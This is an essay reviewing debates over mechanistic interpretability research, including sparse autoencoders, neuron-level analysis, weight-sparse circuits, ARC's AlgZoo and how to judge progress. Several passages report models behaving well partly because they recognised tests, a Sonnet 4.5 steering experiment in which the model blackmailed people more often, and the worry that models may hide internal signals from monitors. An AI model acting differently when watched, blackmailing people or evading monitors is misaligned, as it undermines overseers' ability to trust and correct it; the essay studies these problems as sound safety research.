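In the largest Gemma 3 model, $h$ has 5,376 numbers, so at most 5,376 of these vectors can be at right angles to one another. The model has about 1.3 million neurons, so their vectors have to overlap even if every neuron has exactly one meaning. Cammarata's criticism applies most directly to SAEs trained on neurons, as Bricken and colleagues' were. Many later SAEs, including those in the harmful-intent study, describe the running total instead, so overlapping directions are a real problem for them, whatever one concludes about InceptionV1.

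Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers at Anthropic's Fellows Program, found partial support for Cammarata by studying what neurons add to that total. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they report that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. This neuron has unrelated meanings if judged by the texts that activate it, but only one if judged by its output. They also found that facts are spread over many neurons, as earlier researchers had thought, but that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

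### Objections and practical tests

Prominent researchers were unimpressed by Cammarata's essay. According to the summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch and said that the hard problems remain as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and thought the essay would mislead the public about the state of the field. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall outlook for interpretability. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) describes Nanda more simply as disputing the claim.

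All three reacted in October, before the companion paper and the work by Shone and Dunlap appeared, so Potts's first point is weaker now. The second point still seems right, given how many neurons a model needs for each token.

Hilton's figure is hard to check, but it doesn't directly contradict Cammarata's 90%, because a researcher might label most of a model's neurons and still be unable to explain why it gave a particular answer. Cammarata has also said that some readers took the claims too far and that it remains unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

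Like an SAE's reconstruction error, the share of readable neurons and the rise in loss after pruning are technical metrics that researchers could spend years improving. They don't measure whether neurons are useful. Shone and Dunlap turned to practical tasks in the second part of their study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), where they chose neurons by the texts that activate them and by what they add to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did and helped an auditor find hidden behaviour in fine-tuned models.

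The record of neurons looks a lot like that of SAEs. Both lose to a trained classifier when someone has named the concept and collected examples, and both seem more helpful for discovery. Unlike SAEs, neurons are already part of the model and need no further training. If they do roughly what an SAE does, the case for training SAEs is weaker, even if Cammarata is wrong about why the field adopted them. But the auditing result comes from planted behaviour, so neurons may help less with behaviour that nobody planted.

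Choosing the wrong parts probably does not explain why SAEs did worse than simpler methods either, because probes and prompts would also have been hard to beat using neurons.

### What earlier critics predicted

Some people had doubts about interpretability well before these retrospectives. In *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* (2023), Stephen Casper argued that researchers should judge interpretability tools by whether they can compete with other methods in helping engineers solve real problems. He thought too much of the field's work consisted of hand-picked demonstrations on small problems.

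In May 2024 Casper made the criticism testable by publishing ten predictions about Anthropic's next SAE paper, each with a probability. When the paper on Claude 3 Sonnet appeared later that month, Casper judged that three had come true. All three were demonstrations: readable examples of features, edits that were easy to show off, and a proof of concept for a useful type of task. The other seven, most of which required an SAE to do some practical job well, had not come true. Casper had given the three probabilities above 50% and the other seven probabilities below 50%.

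Casper also scored the paper by adding $1-p$ points for each thing it did and subtracting $p$ points for each thing it didn't do, where $p$ is the predicted probability. The total was −0.74. Since three of the ten happened, the total is

$$3 - \sum_{i=1}^{10} p_i = -0.74,$$

which means that Casper had expected about 3.7 of them. The shortfall is small enough to be chance, although Casper took it as a disappointment. The predictions were good at identifying which kinds of result would appear, but they concerned a single paper and could not show what SAEs would eventually do. On the broader point, the comparisons of 2025 bore Casper out, because SAEs did badly in many of them once researchers included strong baselines.

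At about the same time, Lucius Bushnaq raised a more technical doubt in a 2024 comment in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*. He wrote that inserting one of the best SAEs at a single layer usually made a model predict text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. To study circuits, researchers would need SAEs at several layers at once, which might make the predictions even worse. Bushnaq thought that many people outside the field had missed how large the decline was because papers reported the loss on a scale that made it look small. His comment described only existing SAEs, but it gave an early reason to doubt that they were close to a complete account of a model.

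Charbel-Raphaël Segerie made a much broader case in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), arguing that using interpretability to audit models for deception was out of reach and that researchers had more promising ways to prevent deception. Reviewing the essay around the end of 2024, Segerie was still glad to have written it and still thought it was right about the field's priorities, but said that some of its claims were now incorrect. SAEs and methods that steer models with directions in their activations had made Segerie more optimistic about what interpretability could achieve.

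A few months later, DeepMind's team published its negative results on SAEs, which made one of Segerie's two reasons for greater optimism look weaker. The original claim about deception has held up only in part. Interpretability has since helped researchers find planted motives and evaluation awareness that a model didn't mention. But it has rarely, if ever, caught a deception that nobody planted and that people couldn't have found by reading what the model wrote.

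In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued that models are too complex to reduce to mechanisms a person can understand. They recommended starting from large patterns in a model's activations instead, much as a meteorologist studies weather systems without tracking every molecule. Their essay appeared two months after DeepMind's team cut back on SAEs, so it was partly an explanation of a failure that had already happened.

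Later events have mostly supported Hendrycks and Hiscott. DeepMind and Anthropic have both stopped treating full reverse-engineering as their main goal, and directions taken from simple pairs of prompts worked well in the Sonnet 4.5 audit. But two teams giving up a goal for now doesn't show that it is impossible. The best recent evidence against Hendrycks and Hiscott is the results on neurons, which suggest that a model's smallest parts are more readable than most people thought.

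The critics were right that better scores would not by themselves produce competitive tools, and so far they have been right that a complete account of a large model would not arrive soon. They were less accurate in suggesting that studying a model's internals would contribute little to safety. Companies now use probes to block dangerous requests, and the Sonnet 4.5 audit changed how Anthropic interpreted its own safety tests. Most of these successes came from simpler methods than the ones the critics criticized, which is perhaps why both sides can feel vindicated.

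### Hindsight and the path not taken

Replying to DeepMind's December 2025 account, Hendrycks called the outcome "entirely foreseeable". Hendrycks had been sceptical for years, so this was more than hindsight, but a written prediction like Casper's is better evidence because others can check it and it could have turned out wrong. There is also a selection effect, because critics other than Segerie have seldom returned to their failed predictions.

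The DeepMind team's later statement that it hadn't known how to interpret its metrics matches what Nanda said at the time. In a 2024 reply to Bushnaq, he wrote that "we just don't know how to evaluate SAE quality", though he guessed that SAEs could be useful even so. The team judged only in hindsight that this had been a reason to change course.

The team also says that it could have progressed much faster if it had measured its progress on practical tasks. This cannot be tested directly, but Kantamneni and colleagues' probing study supports it, at least for detection. Newer SAE designs did little better than older ones in that study, so an early test with a cruder SAE would probably have given much the same answer.

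However, some of the evidence against SAEs exists because the team spent that year building them, including the Gemma Scope collection, which several of the negative studies used. If researchers had reported in early 2024 that a crude SAE performed worse than a probe, many people would have replied that better SAEs would fix the problem. Some still argue this, but it was more convincing before anyone had built better SAEs. The year the team regrets may have been necessary to persuade others, or even the team itself, that poor SAEs were not the only problem.

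People who write retrospectives usually have a new direction to defend. In the December account, the team asks other researchers to work in the same way, though it denies that it had to prove its usefulness to Google. Cammarata works for an interpretability company. *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, in The Information, reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about buying it or forming a partnership, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

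These interests affect some statements more than others. DeepMind's team gained little by reporting that SAEs it had trained performed worse than a simple probe, and Cammarata gained little by withdrawing the interpretation of a circuit that had helped make the field well known, so both admissions are fairly credible. Claims by the same people about the promise of their new directions need the usual evidence.

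The retrospectives are also not independent of one another. DeepMind's team thanked Lindsey, Marks and Casper for comments on drafts of its December account, and named all three among the people who had influenced its thinking. Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later. The two labs may agree partly because researchers persuaded one another, rather than reaching the same conclusion separately.

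## The case for long-term research without early uses

SAEs would have had almost no practical results after one year, and some researchers think it reasonable to wait much longer. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team explained its move away from near-complete reverse-engineering. That same month, Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) argued for keeping that goal. Gao works at OpenAI and was the first author of the study that trained a 16-million-unit SAE on GPT-4, but wrote the essay as a personal opinion.

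### Gao's argument

Gao starts with cases where two explanations predict the same behaviour, such as real and feigned honesty. Gao compares testing from the outside to debugging a program with print statements. Each experiment gives a little information, and the overall picture may be misleading. A debugger shows the program's internal state, and programmers who start using one often discover several wrong assumptions at once.

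Partial methods can sometimes do this too. In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, subtracting a direction from the activations showed that the model behaved well partly because it recognised tests. But only a complete account could also rule things out, as Olah hoped to do in 2023.

Gao also expects understanding to carry over to future systems, which may differ greatly from today's. If nobody knows why a fix works, it is hard to predict when it will stop working. One reply to Gao's essay raises a more specific worry about partial methods, which is that a developer who uses an internal signal to select or train models also rewards any model that hides the signal. A deeper understanding might be harder to evade and might let the developer correct the cause of the problem.

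Researchers can't easily predict which knowledge will carry over, though. DeepMind's team thinks much existing mechanistic work transfers poorly. General theories can also be wrong, as Cammarata now argues about superposition.

The rest of the argument concerns feedback. DeepMind's team says that researchers need practical tasks to tell whether they are making progress. Gao thinks that demanding metrics can do the same job, and describes two kinds:

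- **Feature quality:** researchers explain when a feature is active, predict its activity from the explanation alone, put the predictions into the model in place of the real values, and check that the model still works.
- **Circuit faithfulness:** researchers use a test such as causal scrubbing, which swaps activations between inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent. If the explanation is right, the swaps shouldn't hurt performance.

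Gao admits that every existing technique gets "a score of precisely zero" on the strongest metrics of this kind. Gao sees this as room for improvement, but researchers can't use a metric to compare methods if every method scores zero on it. They therefore have to use weaker metrics and adopt stricter ones as their methods improve. Gao concedes that they have little incentive to adopt stricter metrics, because a paper that meets a stricter standard may look no more impressive than an older one. Gao wants the field to value rigour more. The SAE metrics are a discouraging precedent, since researchers knew they were imperfect and relied on them anyway.

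There has been some progress on the feature metric. Tigges and colleagues ran a test of this kind when they simulated neurons from their descriptions, although it covered only strong activations.

Another commenter replying to Gao questions whether anyone can fully understand a model, since it absorbs more detail from the world than a person can hold in mind. Answering one question at a time doesn't solve this, because a perfect answer requires showing that nothing elsewhere in the model would change it. Researchers could settle for answers that are much more reliable than today's, but the commenter then sees little reason to call the programme ambitious instead of pragmatic. This is a fair objection to the word "fully", but it does little to weaken the case for the research. The commenter still wants some people to do it because its results seem more likely to apply to future systems.

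### Circuits small enough to read

Gao's main evidence of progress comes from a study published a month earlier. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections to trace.

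The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest circuit that could do the task with every other part of the model fixed at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary (dense) models that were equally good at predicting text.

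The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects that a token contains a quotation mark, and another records which kind. An attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, then uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies its kind to the end of the string.

Gao contrasts these results with a well-known circuit from 2022 for indirect objects, which lets a model continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". That circuit has more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total, and doesn't explain the layers that contain the neurons. Gao says that the new circuits explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. That would make them more than 200 times smaller, whereas the study found only a 16-fold difference when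 it compared sparse and dense models directly. Counting single channels instead of whole heads probably explains much of this discrepancy. The 2022 researchers also had to explain an existing model, whereas the new study trained models to be explainable.

The 2025 study did use a stricter test than the 2022 one. The 2022 test replaced everything outside the circuit with averages from prompts for the same task, which still contained whatever those prompts had in common, such as the fact that a name should come next. The 2025 test removed this task-specific information by taking averages from the whole range of training text. Deleting the circuit and keeping everything else also badly damaged performance, which suggests the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

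The most convincing result is a prediction about lists. A model has to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues found that it averages a signal for open brackets over the text so far. In simplified form,

$$d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} b_t$$

where $b_t$ is 1 if token $t$ is an open bracket and 0 otherwise. The model writes two brackets if $d$ is above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two open brackets in 10 tokens gives 0.2, so the model correctly writes two. If the same list grows to 40 tokens, $d$ falls to 0.05 and the model wrongly writes one. The researchers predicted this kind of mistake from the circuit, then found it in the complete model and in dense models of similar ability.

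The researchers knew where to look for the fault because of the circuit, although a tester who happened to try long lists would have found it too. What the researchers learned also applied to models trained in a different way. This is what we would expect if Gao's argument is right, though the example is very small.

The method will not scale to frontier models as it stands, because sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao accepts this "terrible cost" because zero weights guarantee that few parts of the model interact. The study's researchers hope either to build readable models about as capable as GPT-3 and look for patterns that recur in larger models, or to connect a sparse model to a dense one for a narrow subject such as deception. Daniel Kokotajlo,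 commenting on Gao's 2025 forum post announcing the study, asked how the approach would extend to a model's high-level goals and principles, which presumably involve far more than a few neurons. The researchers acknowledge that capable models may do complex things in ways that have no simple description.

### Whether the circuits are the model's own

Drori (2026) repeated the main experiment on three language tasks in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*. Sparse models again mostly had smaller circuits. Drori then ran the circuit search on a nonsense task, continuing with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes. The model had presumably never learned the nonsense rule, so the search had built a circuit for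 it from parts that do something else.

Some circuits for real tasks were wrong too. Drori's model chose "him" or "her" correctly in 81% of sentences where both people had the same gender. But when Drori ran the search many times on sentences where the genders differed, it often returned a circuit that relied on the wrong person's name. Such a circuit fails whenever the genders match, so anyone who trusted it would have predicted the model's behaviour incorrectly.

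The original study's circuits may be more faithful than Drori's, because Drori fixed the other parts of the model at zero instead of at their averages. Drori chose zero to get smaller circuits, and regards this choice as part of the lesson, since it improved the score but may have made the explanations worse. With averages, matching a pronoun to a name took about 100 nodes. One commenter suggests switching off random or deliberately awkward subsets of the other parts, to make it harder for the search to find deletions whose effects cancel out.

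Circuit tracing, which Gao lists as another ambitious approach, can go wrong in a similar way. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a toy model in which the true computation takes several steps. The tracing tool can replace these steps with a sum of single-step computations that predicts the right outputs but hides how the model reached them.

Later results are mixed. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, switched off one weight at a time, had a language model write a rule for when the weight matters, and tested the rule on new text. About 15% and 10% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models had rules that passed the strictest version of the test, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. Sparse training helps, but even in models built to be readable, most nonzero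 weights have no short description that passes. A rule for when a weight matters also doesn't explain what the weight does.

In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), circuits of 20 neurons reproduced a model's prediction in 14 of 16 cases. In some cases, deleting the circuit left much of the prediction intact, which indicates that other parts of the model could also produce it. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced circuits through the neurons of ordinary models and found that these circuits were as sparse as those made of SAE units. If this holds up, ambitious research may not need specially trained models.

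### Curiosity and unforeseen uses

Gao expects full understanding to be useful eventually, while David Bau, who runs an academic interpretability lab, defends research that may have no use at all. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) compares the field to glassmaking in seventeenth-century Venice, where craftsmen made lenses for spectacles. In 1609 Galileo used Venetian glass to improve the newly invented spyglass from threefold to twentyfold magnification. The Venetian senators doubled his salary because he could show them distant ships hours before they were visible to the naked eye. Galileo then pointed the telescope at the sky, where it had no practical use, and saw the moons of Jupiter.

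A reader objected that Galileo was not idly curious, since he hoped to settle a long argument about whether the Earth moves. Bau agreed and revised the text. In Galileo's story, a useful tool, the spyglass, also came first and made a scientific discovery possible within about a year and a half. Ambitious interpretability needs an example of the reverse, in which a discovery later leads to something useful. Bau's better argument is that AI gives people a second example of intelligence to study, one they can take apart, and that questions about what thinking is deserve answers for their own sake. Someone can accept this completely and still doubt that the answers will make AI safer.

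Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argues in a reply to DeepMind's December account that planning research around its expected impact steers people away from major discoveries, because it is nearly impossible to predict how such discoveries will matter. Ngo asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how mechanics or evolution would change the world before working out their theories.

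This argument seems right about Newton and Darwin, but it doesn't favour reverse-engineering networks over any other research that interests people. If nobody can foresee the uses of a discovery, the hope of detecting deception isn't a reason to choose this programme. Newton could also check his theory frequently against the tides and planetary orbits, long before anyone used it to build a machine. SAE researchers lacked a comparable check for several years.

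Others in the discussion replied that most progress comes from small improvements and that curiosity about how to build intelligence helped create the risk.

### Cases in which understanding paid off

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) lists discoveries that led to better AI models. The list is brief, and Potts doesn't examine whether the improvements would have happened without them.

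One example is the induction head, an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If "A B" has appeared in a text and "A" appears again, the head makes "B" more likely. Researchers had described these heads by 2022. Late that year, a team was working on state-space models, which are an alternative to the usual design and handle long texts with less computation. The team tested existing state-space models on artificial tasks, including one named after the induction head. The models were bad at recalling earlier tokens, so the team designed H3 to correct this.

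Here the understanding did affect the design, by suggesting a test. But researchers studying memory in neural networks had used similar recall tests for years, so someone might have found the weakness anyway. The designers needed to know that good language models have this skill more than they needed to know exactly how the heads produce it. Zoology is a kit for such tests, and its developers call artificial tasks crucial for finding problems before they build larger models, according to a description reproduced in the software directory Ecosyste.ms.

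In two of Potts's other cases, it is clearer that looking inside the models led directly to improvements. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus made pictures of what the layers of a leading image classifier responded to, saw flaws in those layers and changed the design, which gave better results. Later, researchers noticed that vision models were storing information in unimportant background patches, and gave them spare "register" tokens to use instead.

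In all of these examples, the useful result came quickly. Zeiler and Fergus reported the pictures and the better classifier in the same paper, register tokens were introduced in the same paper as the finding that led to them, and H3 appeared within about a year of the main work on induction heads. These examples are good evidence that understanding a model can be useful, but they fit DeepMind's advice to look for early results at least as well as they fit Gao's.

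Bau also cites a study in which researchers led by Lisa Schut taught people something an AI had learned. They searched the activations of AlphaZero, a chess program, for concepts that seemed to be missing from human games. They then showed four leading grandmasters positions that illustrated these concepts, along with AlphaZero's moves, and the grandmasters did better on further positions of the same kind. The researchers used interpretability to choose the lessons, so it did contribute. But strong players had been learning from computer moves for decades, and the grandmasters were given no explanation in words. Measuring what interpretability added would require comparing them with players of similar strength who studied AlphaZero positions picked without looking inside the program.

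Potts cites number theory, information theory and neural networks as fields that people once considered obscure and that took a long time to become useful. Number theory is the best example. RSA encryption, invented in 1977, relies on a theorem that Euler proved in the eighteenth century. The other two fit less well, because Claude Shannon developed information theory while working on communication at a telephone company's laboratory, and researchers tested neural networks on practical tasks such as reading handwritten digits long before the networks became popular.

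A list of successes can't show how often research without early uses eventually becomes important. Five examples would be just as impressive whether 5 or 50 of every 100 obscure fields had succeeded. To estimate the odds, someone would have to start with fields that looked promising but had no practical use at some past date, and count how many later became important.

### AlgZoo

Potts also thinks neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, because the networks are human-made and deterministic. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* makes a similar case, noting that researchers can see every weight and run any experiment they like. Goodfire has a commercial interest in optimism, although it says success isn't guaranteed.

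ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a good test of this argument. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, released a collection of models with between 8 and 1,408 weights. The ones it has studied most find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. They read one number $x_t$ at a time and update a short list of neurons $h$:

$$h_{t+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W^{hh}h_t + W^{hi}x_t\big)$$

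ARC counts a model as explained when someone can work out its accuracy by reasoning from its weights, without running it on examples. In practice, the calculation should be at least as accurate as running the model on random inputs with the same amount of computation. For full understanding, ARC also adds up, in bits, the facts about the weights that someone had to check instead of derive and any remaining surprise about the accuracy. The total should be no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the model.

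| Weights | Numbers in the sequence | Accuracy | ARC's understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | Full |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less full |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partial |

For the smallest of these models, the explanation takes about 40 bits. Checking that two pairs of slopes match to about 1 part in 2,048 takes 22 of those bits. The model makes so few mistakes because the slopes match this closely. The method checks possible cases almost one by one, and their number grows exponentially with sequence length, so it doesn't work for a model with 432 weights.

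ARC therefore looked for features in the larger model. A neuron can compare two numbers because $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b) = \max(a,b) - b$, and ARC found five neurons that use this to track the largest number so far, in some cases with one position left out. Leaving out positions is a sensible way to do the task. In the sequence 3, 7, 5, the largest remaining number is 5 if the 7 is left out, and 7 if either of the others is. This shows that the largest number is in the middle and that the second-largest is 5. ARC used this idea to build a 99% accurate model by hand, but couldn't match most of the trained model's 16 neurons to it or calculate the trained model's accuracy.

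By most people's standards, ARC understands quite a lot about this model. Its definition of understanding is stricter than Gao's, and it says its approach may not be interpretability at all, since a calculation could succeed without any person following it. Very small models may also be unusually hard to explain for their size, because they have no spare neurons and must use each one for several purposes. Even so, full access and unlimited experiments were not enough to explain 432 weights, and a model with 10 billion weights is over 20 million times larger.

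Readers of the announcement made some progress. One found a simple formula that closely fits four of the neurons, and another worked out much of how the model stores positions. When asked to turn that explanation into an estimate of accuracy, the second reader replied with further analysis of the model's steps.

ARC has since had a clearer success on a different problem, estimating the average output of a simple network from its weights. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) describes a method that, with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, sometimes matched the accuracy of running the network on random inputs while using less than a hundredth of the computation. It did even better on rare outputs, which matter for safety because a model may misbehave too rarely for testing to catch. But these networks had random weights, so they had learned nothing that needed explaining, and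 ARC expects trained networks to be much harder. ARC has also helped to organise a public contest on estimating networks' outputs from their weights. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* describes a second round, open until October 2026, with networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep.

ARC published the basic method in 2022 but only found the details that made it accurate after setting the goal of outperforming random inputs. *Competing with sampling* credits most of ARC's recent progress to this goal, which was more concrete than its earlier ones and closer to useful applications. So Gao is right, in the dispute with DeepMind, that long-term research can get good feedback without a practical task. But ARC's metric compares its method with the simplest alternative, which the usual SAE metrics never did.

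### Researchers and time

DeepMind's team accepts that basic science may produce the most important insights and that part of the field should pursue it. But the team expects that too many people already choose curiosity-driven work, because many researchers enjoy it most. It therefore suggests that the next person deciding what to work on should probably choose something more practical.

DeepMind's team did not count how many researchers were doing each kind of work, and its claim was more plausible in December 2025 than it is now. Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved towards work that it expects to produce useful results within 18 months. Now that two of the largest teams favour near-term work, one more researcher on a long-term problem probably contributes more than they would have a year ago, even if DeepMind's team was right at the time.

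Time is a more serious difficulty. One supporter of Gao's essay would call a line of research promising if it could produce results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. By that standard, slow progress on AlgZoo is no reason to stop. But a method that is ready in ten years can't help with dangerous systems built three years from now, so the case for waiting depends heavily on how much of the work AI can do.

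AI already does some interpretability research. A language model wrote the rules that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested, and this approach can cover far more weights than people could study by hand. But automation works best when a computer can score each attempt, and an automated search will exploit any flaw in the score. Drori's search found a neat circuit for a nonsense task, even without a language model. A faster search with the same score would produce more of these circuits, so researchers who hope to save time with AI first need a measure of faithfulness that gives such circuits low scores.

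## How to judge progress when metrics and usefulness diverge

Improving technical metrics may not help a team decide whether to keep working on a method. Several groups have proposed other ways to judge progress, most of which involve looking for evidence that would be different if the method were useless.

### What different results are worth

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a new method has a 20% chance of being useful for some practical purpose, and its developers then improve its reconstruction. About 90% of useful methods would improve in this way, but so would 80% of useless ones, because effort tends to improve reconstruction whether or not the method can do anything else. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the method is useful becomes

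$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.18}{0.82} \approx 22\%$$

Suppose also that useful methods fail a practical test 40% of the time and useless ones 90% of the time. The same rule then gives the other rows of this table.

| Result | How often useful methods get it | How often useless methods get it | Chance afterwards that the method is useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction improves | 90% | 80% | 22% |
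| Reconstruction does not improve | 10% | 20% | 11% |
| One practical failure | 40% | 90% | 10% |
| Three independent practical failures | 6.4% | 72.9% | 2% |
| One practical success | 60% | 10% | 60% |

Better reconstruction barely changes the estimate. The developers would need about 15 independent improvements to learn as much as from one practical success, and real improvements are not independent, since each design builds on the last. They would learn more from reconstruction failing to improve than from it improving. This fits the view of Karvonen and colleagues that good reconstruction is necessary but not sufficient.

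The 2% figure depends on the three failures being independent. If a single cause, such as badly chosen tasks, explains all of them, the second and third failures add nothing and the chance stays at 10%. A less extreme case gives nearly the same answer. Say there is a 30% chance that the tasks suit the method so badly that it would fail all of them even if it were useful. To keep the overall failure rates at 40% and 90%, useful methods must fail 1/7 of suitable tasks and useless ones 6/7. The chances of three failures are then

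$$0.3 + 0.7\left(\tfrac{1}{7}\right)^3 \approx 0.302 \quad\text{(useful)}, \qquad 0.3 + 0.7\left(\tfrac{6}{7}\right)^3 \approx 0.741 \quad\text{(useless)}$$

and the method still has a 9% chance of being useful.

The early failures of SAEs at detection, steering and unlearning may well have shared a cause like this, since the researcher named the concept in advance in all three tasks. These failures are therefore much weaker evidence about other uses of SAEs.

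### Choosing a proxy task

The most detailed set of rules comes from Google DeepMind's team. Researchers first name a final goal, which the team calls a North Star. This goal usually concerns future models, so nobody can test it directly. Researchers then pick a proxy task that they can measure on today's models and that should show whether they are getting closer to the goal. According to Nanda, the proxy task helps ensure that findings are true, and the goal helps ensure that they are useful.

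For evaluation awareness, the final goal is that models should not act differently when people test them. The proxy task is to suppress this difference in a current model that shows it. Another project aimed to control what a model learns from flawed training data. The researchers trained a model on data in which every example contained a misleading cue, and the task was to stop the model from learning the cue without changing the data. That restriction makes the task a better proxy because developers may one day be unable to remove all such cues, including hints that a capable model might use to recognise that it is in training.

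Researchers check a proxy task by asking whether success on it would make them believe they were closer to the goal. The team thinks lower reconstruction error fails this check because it has no clear goal behind it. The check is a rough version of the calculation above. A task is worth running if useful methods would perform differently on it than useless ones.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) think this is not strict enough. They argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that success on a proxy supports a conclusion about the goal only if it rules out other explanations under which a method would pass the proxy but fail the goal. For example, the steering in the Sonnet 4.5 audit might have worked by removing something related to ethics rather than the model's awareness of being tested. DeepMind's team also calls ruling this out a core difficulty of the evaluation-awareness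 task, so the disagreement is mostly about how much researchers have to prove before relying on a result. Researchers can rarely rule out every alternative, but they can usually identify the most likely one and test it.

Joshi and colleagues also point out that different tasks require different things from a method. A classifier needs only a description of the activations that keeps two classes separable. Steering requires finding the right group of directions for a concept, and editing a single fact requires isolating that fact. A method that passes a detection test may therefore be far from adequate for editing.

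### Simple methods first

Once researchers have a task, DeepMind's team recommends that they spend a few days on the easiest methods: prompting, steering, linear probes, reading the model's written reasoning, and prefilling the start of its answer. They should develop something new only after these methods have failed and they have found out why. They should try the easy methods first even if they chose the problem because they expected only interpretability to work, since they may be wrong.

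Simple methods are worth trying first partly because a quick method that works leaves time for other problems. Each extra component also adds settings to tune and places for bugs, and people who run large models are unlikely to adopt a method that is hard to maintain. The team does not object to a complicated method that demonstrably does better. What counts as simple depends on what a team already has, so a lab with working attribution graphs should try them early.

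Marks gives a different reason in *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability*. An insight that lets researchers do something nobody else can do is unlikely to be illusory or trivial. Checks such as randomising the weights can expose illusions, like the saliency maps that looked just as convincing on random networks, but only the illusions somebody has thought of. They don't show whether a true insight is important. Marks compares interpretability without useful applications to neuroscience, which has produced many sound findings about the brain but, as far as Marks knows, no truth serum better than alcohol. Unless researchers compare what their insights let them do with what others can already do, it is hard to tell whether a field is close to a useful result or very far from one.

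Marks recommends comparing an interpretability method with other methods in a "fair fight", in which all of them get the same resources. If the interpretability method uses examples about honesty to make a model more honest, for instance, researchers should also try putting those examples in a prompt and fine-tuning on them. In a harder contest, which Marks calls "no holds barred", the competing methods could also use newly collected data. By Marks's own account, the method that Marks and others used to remove gender from a classifier of professions would certainly have lost that contest.

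Outperforming other methods that use the same data is enough to show that an insight is real. But a developer deciding what to use can also collect more data, so an interpretability method has to outperform that option too. Much of the confusion about whether interpretability "works" may come from mistaking the first result for the second.

### Time limits and final checks

DeepMind's team sets a time limit for projects that start from curiosity instead of a task, and aims to know within two weeks whether a direction shows promise. The researchers review what they have found every few days. At the end, they look for a task that confirms it, preferably after talking to someone outside the project. If they find none, they may extend the work once, for another fixed period.

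Any limit like this will end some good projects. In the invented example, dropping every method after one failed test would eliminate 40% of the useful ones. Allowing a second, independent test would cut this to 16%, but would let through 19% of the useless methods instead of 10%. A single extension is a reasonable compromise if tests are quick. The team accepts that two weeks is too short for work such as designing new model architectures, and elsewhere it describes the limit more loosely, as a point at which researchers should consciously decide whether to continue.

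The final check should not depend on interpretability's own concepts. According to the team, the claim that an SAE unit matters causally and seems to represent evaluation awareness is weak evidence. If steering with a direction made from prompts about tests changes how often the model resorts to blackmail, that is better evidence, because someone who doubts everything about SAEs can still check it.

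According to the same account, Lindsey's team at Anthropic instead starts from an interesting question or behaviour and tries many tools until it understands what is going on. Lindsey finds practical tasks useful as a final check but not much help along the way, and worries about concentrating on them too early. The steering work on Sonnet 4.5 began when the researchers wondered what would happen if they made the model think it was in real use, and they found that it blackmailed people more often.

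The researchers could not sensibly have aimed for that result, because a search for the directions that produce the most misbehaviour would find directions that cause it whatever the model believed about being tested. They could only aim to stop the model from recognising tests. Many directions stopped it from mentioning tests without leading to blackmail, and the researchers had to explore further to find out why.

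In another project, researchers working with Lindsey spent a month or two asking what a model's "assistant" character consists of, without a precise goal. They eventually found a direction in the activations that seemed to correspond to it. They settled on a task only after that, testing whether keeping the model's activations high along this direction made it harder to jailbreak without making it less capable. A two-week limit with one two-week extension might have ended the project before they found anything.

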